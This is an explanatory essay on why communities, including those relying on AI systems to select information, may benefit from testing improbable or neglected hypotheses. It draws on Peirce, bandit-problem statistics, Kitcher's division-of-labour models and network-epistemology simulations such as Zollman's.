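# The value of exploring weak or unpopular hypotheses when AI systems select and supply information

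## Why an unlikely hypothesis can be worth testing

A hypothesis is a proposed answer to a question that the evidence has not settled. Any society has far more hypotheses than it can test, and people decide which to take seriously partly based on what they read, whom they ask and what their colleagues work on. AI systems now do a good deal of that choosing for them. Search engines rank pages, chatbots answer questions, and research assistants built on language models (programs trained on large bodies of text) summarise literatures, suggest experiments and score proposals. Developers mostly aim for these systems to give the answer most likely to be right.

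A person who has to act today is usually best served by the most probable answer. But a community also has to find out where its beliefs are wrong, and many of the ideas that could correct them look improbable or have hardly any supporters. Most of these ideas are false, but a few are true and important, and nobody can tell which without testing some of them. The worry about AI is that systems built to supply probable answers will leave fewer people testing anything else. Philosophers and statisticians studied the underlying problem long before chatbots existed, and their results make the worry more precise.

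### Believing a hypothesis and working on it

A *weak* hypothesis is one that current evidence makes improbable, while an *unpopular* one has few people who hold it or work on it, whatever the evidence. Weak hypotheses can be popular, as when people keep believing in a food supplement after several trials have found no effect. A guess about the breeding habits of an obscure beetle may have no supporters only because nobody has looked, and some unpopular ideas, like the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, turn out to be right. An unpopular hypothesis that is not weak needs only some attention, but testing a weak one has to be justified, because it will probably turn out to be false.

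A scientist can have good reason to *pursue* a hypothesis without believing it. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan drew this distinction in the 1970s, and *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) refines it. Scientists should rely on evidence when deciding whether to accept a theory, which means treating it as if it were true. But a theory needs only some promise to be worth pursuing, which means making it precise, working out its consequences and testing them. An analogy or the theory's simplicity can be a good reason to spend a month working on it, even though either is a poor reason to believe it.

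Laudan proposed judging a research tradition's promise by its rate of progress, and pursuing the tradition that is solving problems faster than its rivals. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised this proposal with cognitive science in mind, at a time when it was disputed whether that field was worth pursuing. Laudan's measure also doesn't help with a hypothesis that nobody has worked on yet, because such a hypothesis has no rate of progress.

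The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901, republished in 2013) that disproving a single hypothesis can take the life's labour of several able people, while the number of hypotheses about which people know next to nothing may be endless. Since nobody can test them all, Peirce argued in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) that the leading consideration in choosing one to test should be economy of "money, time, thought, and energy". The best hypothesis to take up is therefore the one that an inquirer can most easily refute if it is false. In a passage republished as *The Uncertainty of Scientific Results* (2004), Peirce held that being easy to refute "far outweighs the trifling merit of being likely". A likely hypothesis is one that fits preconceived ideas, and scientists are trying to find the errors in those ideas.

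This does not justify testing unlikely hypotheses in general. In the same passage, Peirce advised inquirers to make each hypothesis as near an even bet as possible, which is roughly where we learn most from a yes-or-no test. The economy of research favours tests that take few resources relative to what we could learn from them. Duerr and Fischer compare the expected gain in knowledge with the resources a test is expected to take. They give the example of the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists expected to learn a great deal whether or not they found the particle.

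### Exploration and exploitation

Statisticians met the same trade-off in medicine. A *bandit problem*, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, is a repeated choice among options with unknown success rates, where the only way to learn about an option is to try it. *Exploitation* means choosing the option that looks best now, and *exploration* means trying another to learn about it. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, the biostatistician Donald Berry (2025) calls the pair "earn and learn" and uses an example with four patients to show why they are inseparable.

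In Berry's example, a doctor treats four patients in turn and has two treatments, for each of which every cure rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. The first patient gets treatment 1 and recovers, so the second gets it too, but does not recover. Treatment 1's expected cure rate is now back at 50%, the same as treatment 2's. Treatment 2 is the only right choice for the third patient, because it is equally likely to cure that patient and the doctor would learn more from the result about how to treat the fourth. With the best strategy, the average chance of a cure over the four patients is 5/9, or 56%, against 50% for any scheme that ignores the results as they come in. With 100 patients it is 65%, and as the number grows it approaches two-thirds.

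The preference for treatment 2 comes entirely from its *exploration value*, which is what a community can expect to gain later from testing an option now, beyond the immediate payoff. In Berry's case, the two treatments have the same expected immediate payoff, so exploration value decides between them. A weak hypothesis has a lower expected immediate payoff than its rival, so its exploration value must be large enough to make up the difference.

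### A treatment that will probably fail

Suppose an established treatment cures 50% of patients. A rival treatment has a 10% chance of curing 70% and a 90% chance of curing 40%, so its expected cure rate is 0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 40% = 43%. A reliable adviser therefore recommends the established treatment to every patient, and each recommendation is right for the patient who receives it. But because no patient tries the rival, there is never any new evidence about it, and the estimated chance that it is better stays at 10%.

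Doctors could give the rival treatment to the first 20 of 1,000 patients and switch the other 980 to it only if at least 13 of the 20 recover.

1. The trial itself costs something. Twenty patients each give up seven percentage points, which comes to 20 × 0.07 = 1.4 cures.
2. If the rival really cures 70%, the chance that at least 13 of 20 recover is 77%. The switch then brings 980 × 0.20 = 196 extra cures. Weighted by the 10% chance that the rival is this good, that is 0.10 × 0.77 × 196, or about 15.1 cures.
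3. If the rival cures only 40%, luck still produces 13 or more recoveries 2.1% of the time, and the mistaken switch costs 980 × 0.10 = 98 cures. Weighted by the 90% chance, that is 0.90 × 0.021 × 98, or about 1.9 cures.
4. The balance is 15.1 − 1.9 − 1.4, an average gain of about 12 cures.

Thirteen is the smallest number of recoveries that would justify switching to the rival treatment. After 13 recoveries, the probability that the rival is better has risen from 10% to 56%, and its expected cure rate has risen to 57%. After 12, its expected cure rate is still only 48%, so the established treatment remains the better choice.

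The gain of 12 cures is an average, and a slightly misleading one, because almost no single run comes close to it. In about 90 runs out of 100, the doctors drop the rival and gain little from the trial. Nearly all the gain comes from the 8 runs in 100 in which the rival is good and the trial reveals it. Someone who judged the policy by its typical result would abolish it. Knowing the truth before the first patient would add 20 cures on average (a one-in-ten chance of 200), so a crude test on 20 people provides more than half of that gain.

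The gain is also easy to lose.

| Chance that the rival is better | Patients in all | Average gain from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | +11.9 cures |
| 5% | 1,000 | +3.9 cures |
| 1% | 1,000 | −2.5 cures |
| 10% | 100 | −0.3 cures |

Under the same rule and with 1,000 patients, the trial stops being worthwhile when the rival's chance falls to about 2.5%. At 1%, it isn't worthwhile even if the doctors raise the bar to 15 recoveries. If the chance is fixed at 10%, the trial stops being worthwhile when the number of patients falls to about 120, because too few remain to benefit from the answer. Letting doctors stop the trial after a run of early failures would reduce its expected loss and lower both limits somewhat, though not to zero.

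The number of people an answer will eventually serve, which statisticians call the patient horizon, should determine both whether to run a test and how large to make it. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) shows that for large populations the best trial size grows with the square root of the population, so four times as many patients call for a trial twice as large. In one of its examples, there are 100 patients, a standard treatment known to cure half, and a new treatment nobody knows anything about. The best trial in that case has 9 people. Berry contrasts coronary artery disease, which kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, with Tay–Sachs disease, which affects fewer than 50 American newborns a year. A large trial that is reasonable for coronary artery disease would make no sense for Tay–Sachs.

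Outside medicine, the horizon is everything that later depends on the answer, which can be very large for a basic scientific question. The other inputs are harder to obtain. The example gives the 10%, 70% and 40% and assumes immediate results, but for most weak hypotheses someone has to guess these numbers. An enthusiast who guesses 10% when the true figure is 1% will run many losing trials.

### Why individuals test too little

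In the example, 20 people bear the burden of the trial and 980 benefit from it. A patient who understood this would rather be treated after the trial than take part in it. A doctor who considered only the current patient would never start the trial. Medical ethics partly supports this choice, since the principle of equipoise lets physicians enrol patients only when there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better.

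Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, described chemists who all want to find the structure of a very important molecule. X-ray photographs give each of them a better chance than guesswork and model building, so every chemist, being rational, uses X-rays. If only model building can reveal this particular molecule's structure, they never find it. Kitcher argued that distinguishing between believing a theory and working on it does not by itself solve this problem. Someone who aims to hold true beliefs should also work on the better-supported theory, since work on a theory that is probably false will probably lead to more falsehoods. Working on the weaker idea begins to look rational only to someone who considers what everyone else is doing.

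Kitcher's model shows how much that can matter. A method's chance of success rises with the number of people *n* working on it, quickly at first and then more slowly towards a ceiling *p*. The formula is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where *k* measures how quickly the chance rises as people join. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that at most one method will work. With 20 chemists, two methods with ceilings of 60% and 30%, and k = 0.5, the community has a 60% chance of success if everyone uses the better method and an 89% chance if 11 use it and 9 use the other. Splitting the group helps because the first few people on a neglected method raise its chance of success far more than the last few add to a crowded one.

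Kitcher argued that vanity could move chemists to model building even if public spirit did not. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everybody using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. With all 20 chemists on X-rays, each has a 3% chance of the prize. The first to switch to model building has about a 12% chance. Chemists keep switching until 14 use X-rays and 6 build models, which gives the community an 88% chance of success, almost the best it can do. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used the same reasoning to explain why science gives credit for a discovery only to whoever makes it first. A second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, and a reward that reflects this spreads researchers across programmes efficiently.

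So ambition can correct for underinvestment, but not always, and weak hypotheses tend to be the ones that miss out. Some methods produce nothing until enough people work on them. Kitcher found that in a large community, a scientist who switches to such a method alone gains nothing, so everybody can stay with the favourite unless the head of a laboratory moves a whole group at once. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens 2013) examines further ways in which the priority rule might fall short. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, notes that the models also require every scientist to know what every other scientist is doing, as well as each project's chance of success for a given number of workers. Nobody knows that chance for an idea that hardly anybody has explored.

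Kitcher's own algebra also limits the case for testing unlikely theories. Dividing a community between two rival theories is worthwhile if p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁, where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the theories, p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems once enough people work on it, u₁ is the value of everyone having developed the true theory, and u₂ is the smaller value of settling the question with the community divided. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, almost any prospect of settling the question justifies a split. If they are 0.95 and 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.9 × u₁, and the condition hardly ever holds. Kitcher built this part of the model for theories that are almost equally probable. The case for testing a very unlikely hypothesis has to rest on the example of the 20 patients, where the test is tiny compared with what depends on it.

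An older defence of rival opinions does not rely on probabilities. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as absolute certainty. In his summary of the argument, he added that a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth, and that people who never hear a true opinion contested come to hold it as a prejudice. The twentieth-century philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who drew heavily on Mill, applied the point to science. On Shaw's reconstruction in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science* (2018), Feyerabend held that scientists need alternatives to test the accepted theory at all, because the significance of an awkward result can change once a rival explains it. He also defended tenacity, the practice of sticking with a theory in trouble to give it time to develop, and set no time limit on it. That goes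 too far if testing is expensive, because every failed idea would keep its funding. Mill gives a reason not to suppress an opinion, but that falls well short of a reason to fund research on it. To help with this problem, Shaw combines Feyerabend's pluralism with Peirce's economics. Modellers have since argued for a more limited variety, called transient diversity, which lasts until a community has compared its options and then gives way to agreement.

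### What "reliable" means for an AI system

The adviser in the treatment example was reliable, and its advice kept people from using the rival treatment. Whether an AI system has the same effect depends on which kind of reliability its developers built into it.

People who call an AI system accurate may mean that its *single best answer* is usually correct. When asked which treatment is better, such a system names the established one and is right nine times in ten, but the user sees no sign that another treatment is sometimes better.

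They may mean that its *probabilities are calibrated*, meaning that of all the statements to which it assigns 5%, about 5 in 100 turn out to be true. Such a system need not hide a weak hypothesis. It can report a 5% hypothesis as 5%, which is enough to justify the trial in a population of 1,000 patients. But whether its answer shows the value of a test depends on the question. If a user asks for the chance that the rival will cure the next patient, a calibrated system gives 43%. It would give the same answer for a treatment that doctors know from long use to cure exactly 43% of patients, which would be pointless to test. The rival has exploration value because its cure rate could turn out to be 40% or 70%, and a user learns this only if the system reports the separate possibilities along with their average.

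Or they may mean that the system draws on *trusted sources only*, such as leading journals and official bodies. This filter selects claims by their source, so it can remove an unpopular hypothesis whether or not the evidence is against it. The user then never sees the hypothesis, even with a low probability attached. The flood of mostly worthless proposals that Peirce described is a good reason to use filters, but the harm they do is harder to notice than the harm from a wrong answer.

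An AI system can affect which hypotheses people test at four points:

- Proposing. A system that suggests hypotheses can offer the probable ones or the ones worth a test. Nyrup, in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, argues that generating a hypothesis and choosing one to pursue should answer to the same standard, namely whether it is worth pursuing.
- Retrieving. A search tool determines which existing claims and data reach the user, and a report on the rival treatment that it does not find might as well not exist.
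- Ranking. A claim on the fortieth line of a list is available in principle, and few people will read it.
- Judging. Systems that score grant applications, papers or ideas come closest to deciding what a community tests. One that scores proposals by the probability that the hypothesis is true will turn down the 20-patient trial, since nine times in ten the rival treatment is worse.

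## Simulations of how scientists share results

Kitcher's chemists knew from the start how likely each method was to succeed, but real scientists have to learn this by using the methods, and they learn much of it from colleagues' results. *Network epistemology* studies how the pattern of communication among inquirers affects what they believe, mostly using computer simulations. Its best-known finding is that a community of honest, competent scientists can be more likely to find the better of two methods if its members see less of each other's work. Philosophers often cite this finding as a reason to protect diversity of opinion, but it holds under narrower conditions than its fame suggests.

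The model came from economics, where in 1998 Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal imagined an endless line of people who each see only the results of the two people next to them. Under mild assumptions, such a line always eventually settles on the better of two actions. This is no longer guaranteed if everyone can also see the results of one small group, which Bala and Goyal called the royal family, because a run of bad luck in that group can mislead everyone at once. The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied the model to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

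### The model step by step

Zollman published a simple simulation in 2007 and a fuller one in 2010. In each round of the fuller one, every simulated scientist chooses between two methods, such as two treatments for a disease. Each method has a fixed success rate that none of the scientists know.

1. Each scientist uses the method with the higher estimated success rate. Nobody tries the other one just to learn about it.
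2. The scientist applies the method a fixed number of times (1,000 in Zollman's runs) and counts the successes.
3. The scientist reports the count to neighbours in the network and hears theirs.
4. Everyone revises their estimates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence.

A scientist's belief about a success rate is a *Beta distribution*, a curve over rates from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the scientist's estimate. After *s* successes in *n* trials, Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + s, β + n − s). So α and β work like counts of successes and failures already seen, and the larger they are, the more evidence it takes to move the estimate.

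Suppose everybody knows that the old method works half the time. Two scientists start with a Beta(3, 2) prior for the new method, so each expects it to work 60% of the time. Each tries it on ten cases. One sees 3 successes and the other sees 6.

| | Scientist with 3 successes | Scientist with 6 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Results kept apart | Beta(6, 9), mean 0.40: gives up | Beta(9, 6), mean 0.60: continues |
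| Results pooled | Beta(12, 13), mean 0.48: gives up | Beta(12, 13), mean 0.48: gives up |

If they pool their results, both go back to the old method. Nobody then uses the new one, so they get no more evidence about it, and the estimate stays at 0.48 permanently.

Suppose the new method really works 55% of the time. A scientist who relies on their own ten trials will wrongly drop it 26% of the time, and one who also sees the other's ten will do so 25% of the time. Pooling results therefore makes each scientist slightly more accurate. But it also means they always decide the same way, so both drop the method 25% of the time, compared with 7% (0.26 × 0.26) if they keep their results separate.

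Keeping results separate helps only if they are eventually shared. If the scientist who carries on runs another 100 trials, sees 55 successes and then publishes all the results, the colleague's belief moves from Beta(6, 9) to Beta(67, 58). The mean rises to 0.54, so the colleague starts using the method again. In Zollman's networks, most scientists who are not neighbours influence each other more slowly, through the scientists between them.

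The effect depends on evidence about a method coming only from people who use it. If work on the old method also produced evidence about the new one, a community that had wrongly dropped the new method could still discover its mistake. The effect also depends on the first step, in which nobody explores. Zollman defended that step by arguing that jobs and grants reward present success and that each member of a group would rather leave the exploring to someone else.

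### Speed against accuracy

In the 2007 version, all the scientists know the old method's success rate, and each scientist's belief is the probability they assign to the new method being better. Zollman made the new method better in every run, gave the scientists random starting beliefs, and ran 10,000 simulations for each network. In a *cycle*, the scientists form a ring and each hears from two neighbours. A *wheel* is a cycle in which one scientist is also linked to all the others. In a *complete* network, everyone hears from everyone.

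At every size that Zollman tried, the cycle found the better method most often and the complete network least often, with the wheel between them. The order was reversed for speed. Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six people. The share of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure of a network's shape. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any link would have cut the group in two. The five fastest were complete or nearly complete.

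Densely linked groups fail because they overreact. After disappointing results from the new method, about four times as many people switched away from it in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still using the new method, that person was almost three times as likely to give up by the next round in the complete network, although both networks received just one new result. Its members had already heard so much of the same evidence that none of them still had a firm opinion.

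### Few links or stubborn beliefs

In Zollman's 2010 version, making the scientists stubborn was a second way to avoid hasty agreement. In the basic runs, the starting values of α and β lay between 0 and 4, so a single round of results could outweigh them. Zollman then allowed values in the thousands. A scientist who starts at Beta(3000, 2000) also expects a 60% success rate, but 9 successes in 20 trials lower that estimate only to 59.9%. With very stubborn scientists, the ranking of the networks reversed. The complete network did best because its members no longer gave up on a method too soon and still received enough evidence to change their minds eventually.

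The cycle did badly with stubborn scientists, mostly because its members often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. Suppose the scientist at Beta(3000, 2000) favors a method that actually works 49.9% of the time, while its rival works 50% of the time. It takes about 500,000 trials to bring the scientist's estimate down to 50%. At 1,000 trials a round, that is 500 rounds for someone working alone, but about 71 for someone who also hears from six colleagues using the same method. Stubbornness or scarce information alone can preserve a rival method for a while, but the combination can sustain belief in a worse method almost indefinitely.

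Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning that its members should pursue different theories for a while but not indefinitely. Feyerabend had declined to set such a time limit on tenacity. Zollman's conclusion also implies that a scientist who clings to a theory against the evidence may be reasoning badly and still be useful to colleagues, provided that they are free to judge the data for themselves rather than follow that scientist's example.

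### How difficult the problem has to be

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) describes reruns of Zollman's simulations with different settings. Fewer links between scientists helped only when learning was especially hard. According to the paper, Zollman's two methods had success rates of 50% and 50.1%. In 1,000 trials, the better method would average one extra success, while chance typically shifts the count by about 16 either way. With six scientists and a better method that worked 51% of the time, the cycle's advantage fell to about two percentage points. It disappeared at 53%, where the better method averages 30 extra successes in 1,000 trials. That is about twice the typical chance variation, so a group with access to all the data rarely settles on the worse method.

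The advantage grew when each scientist ran fewer trials per round, and it shrank in larger communities. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network chose the better method in 99.12% of runs, and the cycle did so in every run. The complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977, which is a long delay for a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy.

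The extra accuracy from sparse communication can also be worth little. If one method works 50% of the time and the other 50.1%, a community that settles on the wrong one loses one success in every 1,000 uses. A somewhat larger difference can also be hard to detect when there are few scientists and their studies are small, and this is the more realistic case for sparse communication. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that hiding data from members does the most harm in a community that is short of data. Such a community could get the same accuracy faster by recruiting more scientists or running larger studies. It also cannot check in advance whether fewer links would help, because that depends on the difference between the methods, which it is still trying to measure.

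The model also fits contested hypotheses better than unpopular ones, because its random starting beliefs lead about half the scientists to begin by using the new method. If all of them thought it was probably worse, nobody would ever try it, and the shape of the network would make no difference. Sparse links can protect a rival method only if some scientists already use it.

Because Zollman made the new method better in every run, the simulations do not show the effect of having fewer links when the new method is worse. In that case the community always returns to the old method eventually, and fewer links only delay the return. Suppose a sparse network raises the chance of adopting a superior method by ten percentage points. If one new method in ten is superior, the average gain across all new methods is one percentage point, while learning is slower for every one of them. For weak hypotheses,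 most of which are false, this is a strong reason not to restrict communication.

Changing the model's structure affects its results as much as changing its parameters. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (2018), Frey and Šešelja changed how Zollman's model represents a theory's success, exchanges between scientists, and the assessments scientists use to choose what to work on. They concluded that whether links between scientists help or harm, and by how much, depends heavily on the context. In *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* (2018), they argue that simulations of this kind do not justify any conclusions about actual science.

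That last verdict is too sweeping if it includes the point about coinciding mistakes, which follows from arithmetic rather than simulation, but it is right about advice on how many links a community should have. Rosenstock and colleagues similarly reject the recommendation to communicate less, but regard the benefit of transient diversity as robust because it appears across many models. Zollman (2025), reviewing the field in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that the benefit depends on a problem's difficulty, because most people solve easy problems on their own and variety then adds little.

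### Other ways to keep rivals in play

A community can keep a method that looks worse from being abandoned by having scientists try it occasionally. In a 2015 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, each scientist usually picks the method with the best record but tries the other one with a small probability, ε. When ε was low, the cycle still did better than the complete network. When scientists explored more, the complete network did better, because they no longer abandoned a method after a run of bad luck and everyone could learn from each test. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both differences shrank as the problem became easier.

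Exploration of this kind comes closest to the good strategies that statisticians have worked out for bandit problems. But as with the 20-patient trial, individuals left to themselves do too little of it. Funding bodies could correct this by spending most of their money on the leading approach and reserving a small part for its rivals, which they could reduce as the evidence comes in. Not every scientist has to divide their time, since a few laboratories can work on the rival while the rest ignore it. Where research needs expensive equipment, it makes sense to give long grants to laboratories that already work on the less popular approach, because others cannot easily switch to it.

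This raises a manageable ethical problem. Scientists who take on projects that will probably fail are less likely to make a discovery and get credit for it, so a fair system would compensate them. A practical problem is that experts often disagree about which theory is unpromising. A weighted lottery can help. Reviewers reject the hopeless proposals, and the rest have a chance of funding that is higher for proposals that seem more promising but is never zero. Public funders have limited influence, however, because businesses pay for about 72% of research and development in the United States.

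Other mechanisms also preserve variety in simulations, but communities should not promote them. Zollman lists several, including confirmation bias, strong initial opinions and groups that ignore one another. Mild confirmation bias keeps scientists on a theory longer, much as stubbornness does, but too much splits the community into camps that never agree. Distrust between groups has the same effects.

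The philosopher Jingyi Wu modelled a community in which a dominant group ignores the results of a marginalised group, while the marginalised group listens to everyone. The dominant group learns more slowly and so tests more options for longer. The marginalised group sees the results of all those tests and reaches the truth more often, but it may get no credit for being right, and the dominant group may go on being wrong. The added variety does not justify such an arrangement. A community already divided in this way can gain by paying attention to the people it has been ignoring, which is also fairer to them.

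Wu found the same pattern when one group refuses to share its results. Companies read published research but keep their own results secret, so they benefit from everyone else's slower learning. A law requiring companies to publish would spread the benefit, but requiring them to publish immediately might discourage them from doing the research. Requiring publication only after some years would leave them a reason to pay for it.

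Withholding results temporarily is easier to defend. When the Event Horizon Telescope project produced its image of a black hole, four teams worked in isolation with different methods and then compared their pictures. Their agreement was convincing because no team had seen the others' work. Working in isolation keeps several tests of one claim independent, but it doesn't help a rival claim that nobody is testing.

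Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five remedies for premature agreement by their effect on accuracy in general: fewer links, a larger community, stronger initial beliefs, learning methods that adapt, and weak ties between groups. Reducing links was only one of several ways to avoid premature agreement, and greater accuracy often required a lot of resources. From earlier simulations, Jonard and colleagues suggested that a community of semi-isolated groups might combine variety with the spread of good solutions.

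### Rivals that never give way

All these proposals assume that the people who defend a rival theory want to know whether it is true. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner dropped this assumption in 2015 by adding scientists who only want to persuade the others to networks like Zollman's. A stubborn scientist in Zollman's model changes sides after enough evidence, but these biased scientists never do. Rosenstock and colleagues report that better-connected networks were more successful when biased scientists were present.

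When one scientist in a group reports false results, fewer links mean that those results are averaged with fewer honest ones. Suppose a new method works 55% of the time, the old one works 50% of the time, and nine honest scientists are testing the new one. A tenth scientist, paid by the old method's manufacturer, always reports a success rate of 35% for the new method. In a ring, where scientists share results only with their two neighbours, each neighbour of the biased scientist sees three sets of results, including their own, which average (55 + 55 + 35)/3, or 48%. Both neighbours therefore abandon the better method. They never return to it, because they then receive only two reports on it, one of which is false. If everyone shares results with everyone, the average is (9 × 55 + 35)/10, or 53%, and all nine honest scientists keep the better method.

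Propaganda can work without false reports. Holman and Bruner showed in 2017 that when scientists use a variety of methods, a company can fund those whose methods tend to give the results it likes, even if everyone involved is honest. A company can also run honest studies and publicise only the convenient ones. If a method works 55% of the time and each study has ten trials, 26% of the studies will find it less successful than a rival that works half the time. With 100 trials per study the share is about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%. Selective publicity works best where studies are small and differences slight, which is also where Zollman's model gives the most reason for preserving dissent.

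Tobacco companies exploited openness to doubt by funding research on asbestos, a real cause of lung disease, to create uncertainty about whether smoking was a main cause. Even sound research could serve their purpose of delaying the agreement that would have led to action. In such a case, more variety in what scientists study makes the public worse off. An argument for protecting an unpopular hypothesis therefore has to address who is promoting it and what evidence would make them stop, since evidence that would persuade an honest but stubborn scientist will not persuade one who is paid to promote it.

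### Copying what looks successful

In Zollman's model, scientists share data and each draws their own conclusions. Real scientists also borrow each other's theories, usually those that seem to be working. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, ran 2,301 simulations to study how this borrowing affects a field.

The simulated world has between three and eight variables. Most of it is noise, but in some regions the variables are related in ways that a scientist could learn. Between 20 and 200 scientists collect 2,500 observations over 300 rounds. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network trained to compress the observations and reproduce them. The scientists exchange data, and those whose theories fit poorly copy parts of a colleague's theory. *Success bias* is how strongly they prefer to copy the theories that appear to fit best.

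Louis and Dubova measured each theory's perceived success by its fit to data the scientists had collected, and its actual success by its fit to fresh data the scientists could not see, drawn from the part of the world the theory was meant to explain. Perceived success exceeded actual success in every condition, even without copying, and the gap grew with the number of variables.

Success bias raised the average perceived quality of theories but left their average actual quality almost unchanged (a correlation of −0.05). Stronger bias was associated with better results for the worst quarter of theories (0.36) and worse results for the best quarter (−0.57). Even when success-biased communities were good at recognising quality, the median error of their best theories was 88, compared with 68 in communities without the bias. Success bias also made the theories' predictions within each community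 much more alike.

A computer search for the social habits that would make theories seem as successful as possible found a combination of strong success bias and the most flexible theories allowed. Flexible theories can fit chance patterns in a small data set. Compared with randomly chosen settings, this combination ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success and the 32nd for actual success.

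Whether this counts against copying depends on what a field needs. Cosmologists trying to explain dark matter need one excellent theory, and having many poor ones does little harm. For a hospital choosing among procedures already in use, avoiding the worst ones may matter more, and copying apparent success would help. Louis and Dubova also gave every scientist in a community the same habits, so they did not test a mixture of imitators and independent thinkers, which might do better than a community of only one kind.

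The simulations suggest that success bias is a better target than communication in general. Scientists shared data both in communities with strong success bias and in those without it, so sharing data does not explain why the best theories got worse. A field could publish all its data promptly and still discourage everyone from adopting the theory that currently fits best. This would avoid much of the waste that Rosenstock and colleagues found in sparse networks.

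### Holding two theories at once

A scientist can keep track of a rival theory without believing it. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) compares simulated scientists who hold two theories side by side, called pluralists, with monists, who fit everything they observe into a single account. The paper's example is the eighteenth-century dispute over combustion. Phlogiston theory predicts that a burning solid loses mass because it releases a substance, while oxygen theory predicts that it gains mass because it takes up gas.

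A pluralist has a set of predictions under each theory and a separate weight for how well the evidence supports that theory, and can share either or both with colleagues. A monist has only one set of estimates to share.

In one experiment, 16 simulated pluralists observed solids losing mass until round 80 and gaining it from then on. After a delay, they moved from the phlogiston theory to the oxygen theory, and each was unsure for a period in between. A monist can only adjust its estimates in response to new evidence. It cannot register that a different explanation now fits better.

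In another experiment, eight pluralists saw only how much gas was taken up, and eight saw only the change in mass. Both theories started with the same average prediction for gas uptake. When the groups exchanged only predictions throughout the experiment, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers came to favour oxygen. When they also exchanged weights, both groups favoured oxygen.

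A third experiment had four well-informed pluralists and twenty who received only weak evidence of the change in mass. The twenty adopted the oxygen theory if they learned which theory their colleagues favoured. If they heard only their colleagues' predictions, their own became slightly more accurate, but they moved towards the oxygen theory even more slowly than with no communication.

These results support reporting how much confidence scientists have in each rival theory, as well as what the theories predict. They are weaker evidence about whether to trust the colleagues who report it. The simulated scientists partly average each other's weights, so misplaced confidence would spread in the same way, and in this experiment the best-informed members happened to be right. Hallgren and colleagues also did not test whether it is worthwhile to keep working on a theory that has fallen out of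 favour. Both theories remained available throughout without requiring any resources, and nobody had to choose which experiments to run. The model therefore shows how a community can notice that a rival has become the better theory once someone else has gathered the evidence.

Hallgren and colleagues suggest that a language model which merges everything it reads into one account might behave like a monist, refining a theory without noticing that a rival explains the data better. A related difficulty has already appeared in groups of language models that discuss a problem together. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) tested transient diversity in such groups, using two models that are now old. With GPT-4o mini, as predicted, dissent helped when it was introduced under certain conditions and dropped once the group agreed, but did harm when it was permanent. With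 Gemini 2.5 Flash, dissent helped only when the models revised their views as well as varying their answers.

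## Simulations of communities that consult AI

In Zollman's model, a community drops a good method because of unlucky data. Scientists can also agree too soon even with perfect data, if a research approach consists of many choices that have to fit together. Modellers usually study this problem with an *NK landscape*, and philosophers have recently added AI advisers to such models.

### Choices that depend on each other

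An NK landscape describes a problem with N yes-or-no choices, where the value of each choice depends on K of the others. In the smallest interesting case, teams studying a disease might face two linked choices, how to collect data and how to analyse them, and each combination would have a score from 0 to 100.

| | Interviews with a few patients | Large hospital database |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis by hand | 70 | 30 |
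| Machine learning | 20 | 90 |

The best team uses machine learning on the database and scores 90. Another team interviews patients, analyses the answers by hand and scores 70. If that team copies the best team's machine learning but keeps its interviews, its score falls to 20, because a few interviews are too little data for the method. Switching only to the database also lowers its score, because the team can't read so many records by hand. It has to change both at once to reach 90, so if it tests one change at a time it will stay at 70. Modellers call the team's combination of interviews and hand analysis a local peak, because any single change makes the score worse.

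If K is 0, the choices don't affect each other, and anyone who keeps making small improvements reaches the best combination. With 20 choices there are 1,048,576 combinations. If K is 19, its maximum, similar combinations have unrelated scores. Each combination then has a 1 in 21 chance of beating the 20 that differ from it by one choice, so there are about 50,000 local peaks. Modellers of science mostly use values in between, where similar approaches tend to do similarly well but a team may have to accept a lower score before it can reach a higher one.

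### Copying the best, or anything better

Lazer and Friedman, in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, describe a model they published in 2007 in which people search such a landscape while watching their neighbours in a network. People copy their most successful neighbour if that neighbour is doing better than they are. Otherwise, they change one choice at random and keep the change if it helps. Communities with more links and faster copying did better at first but worse in the end, because everyone moved to the same part of the landscape before anyone had searched the rest.

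Larger studies would not solve this problem, although Rosenstock and colleagues suggested them for communities like Zollman's. The agents in Lazer and Friedman's model already know exactly how good each approach they have seen is, but they have no information about the approaches that nobody has tried.

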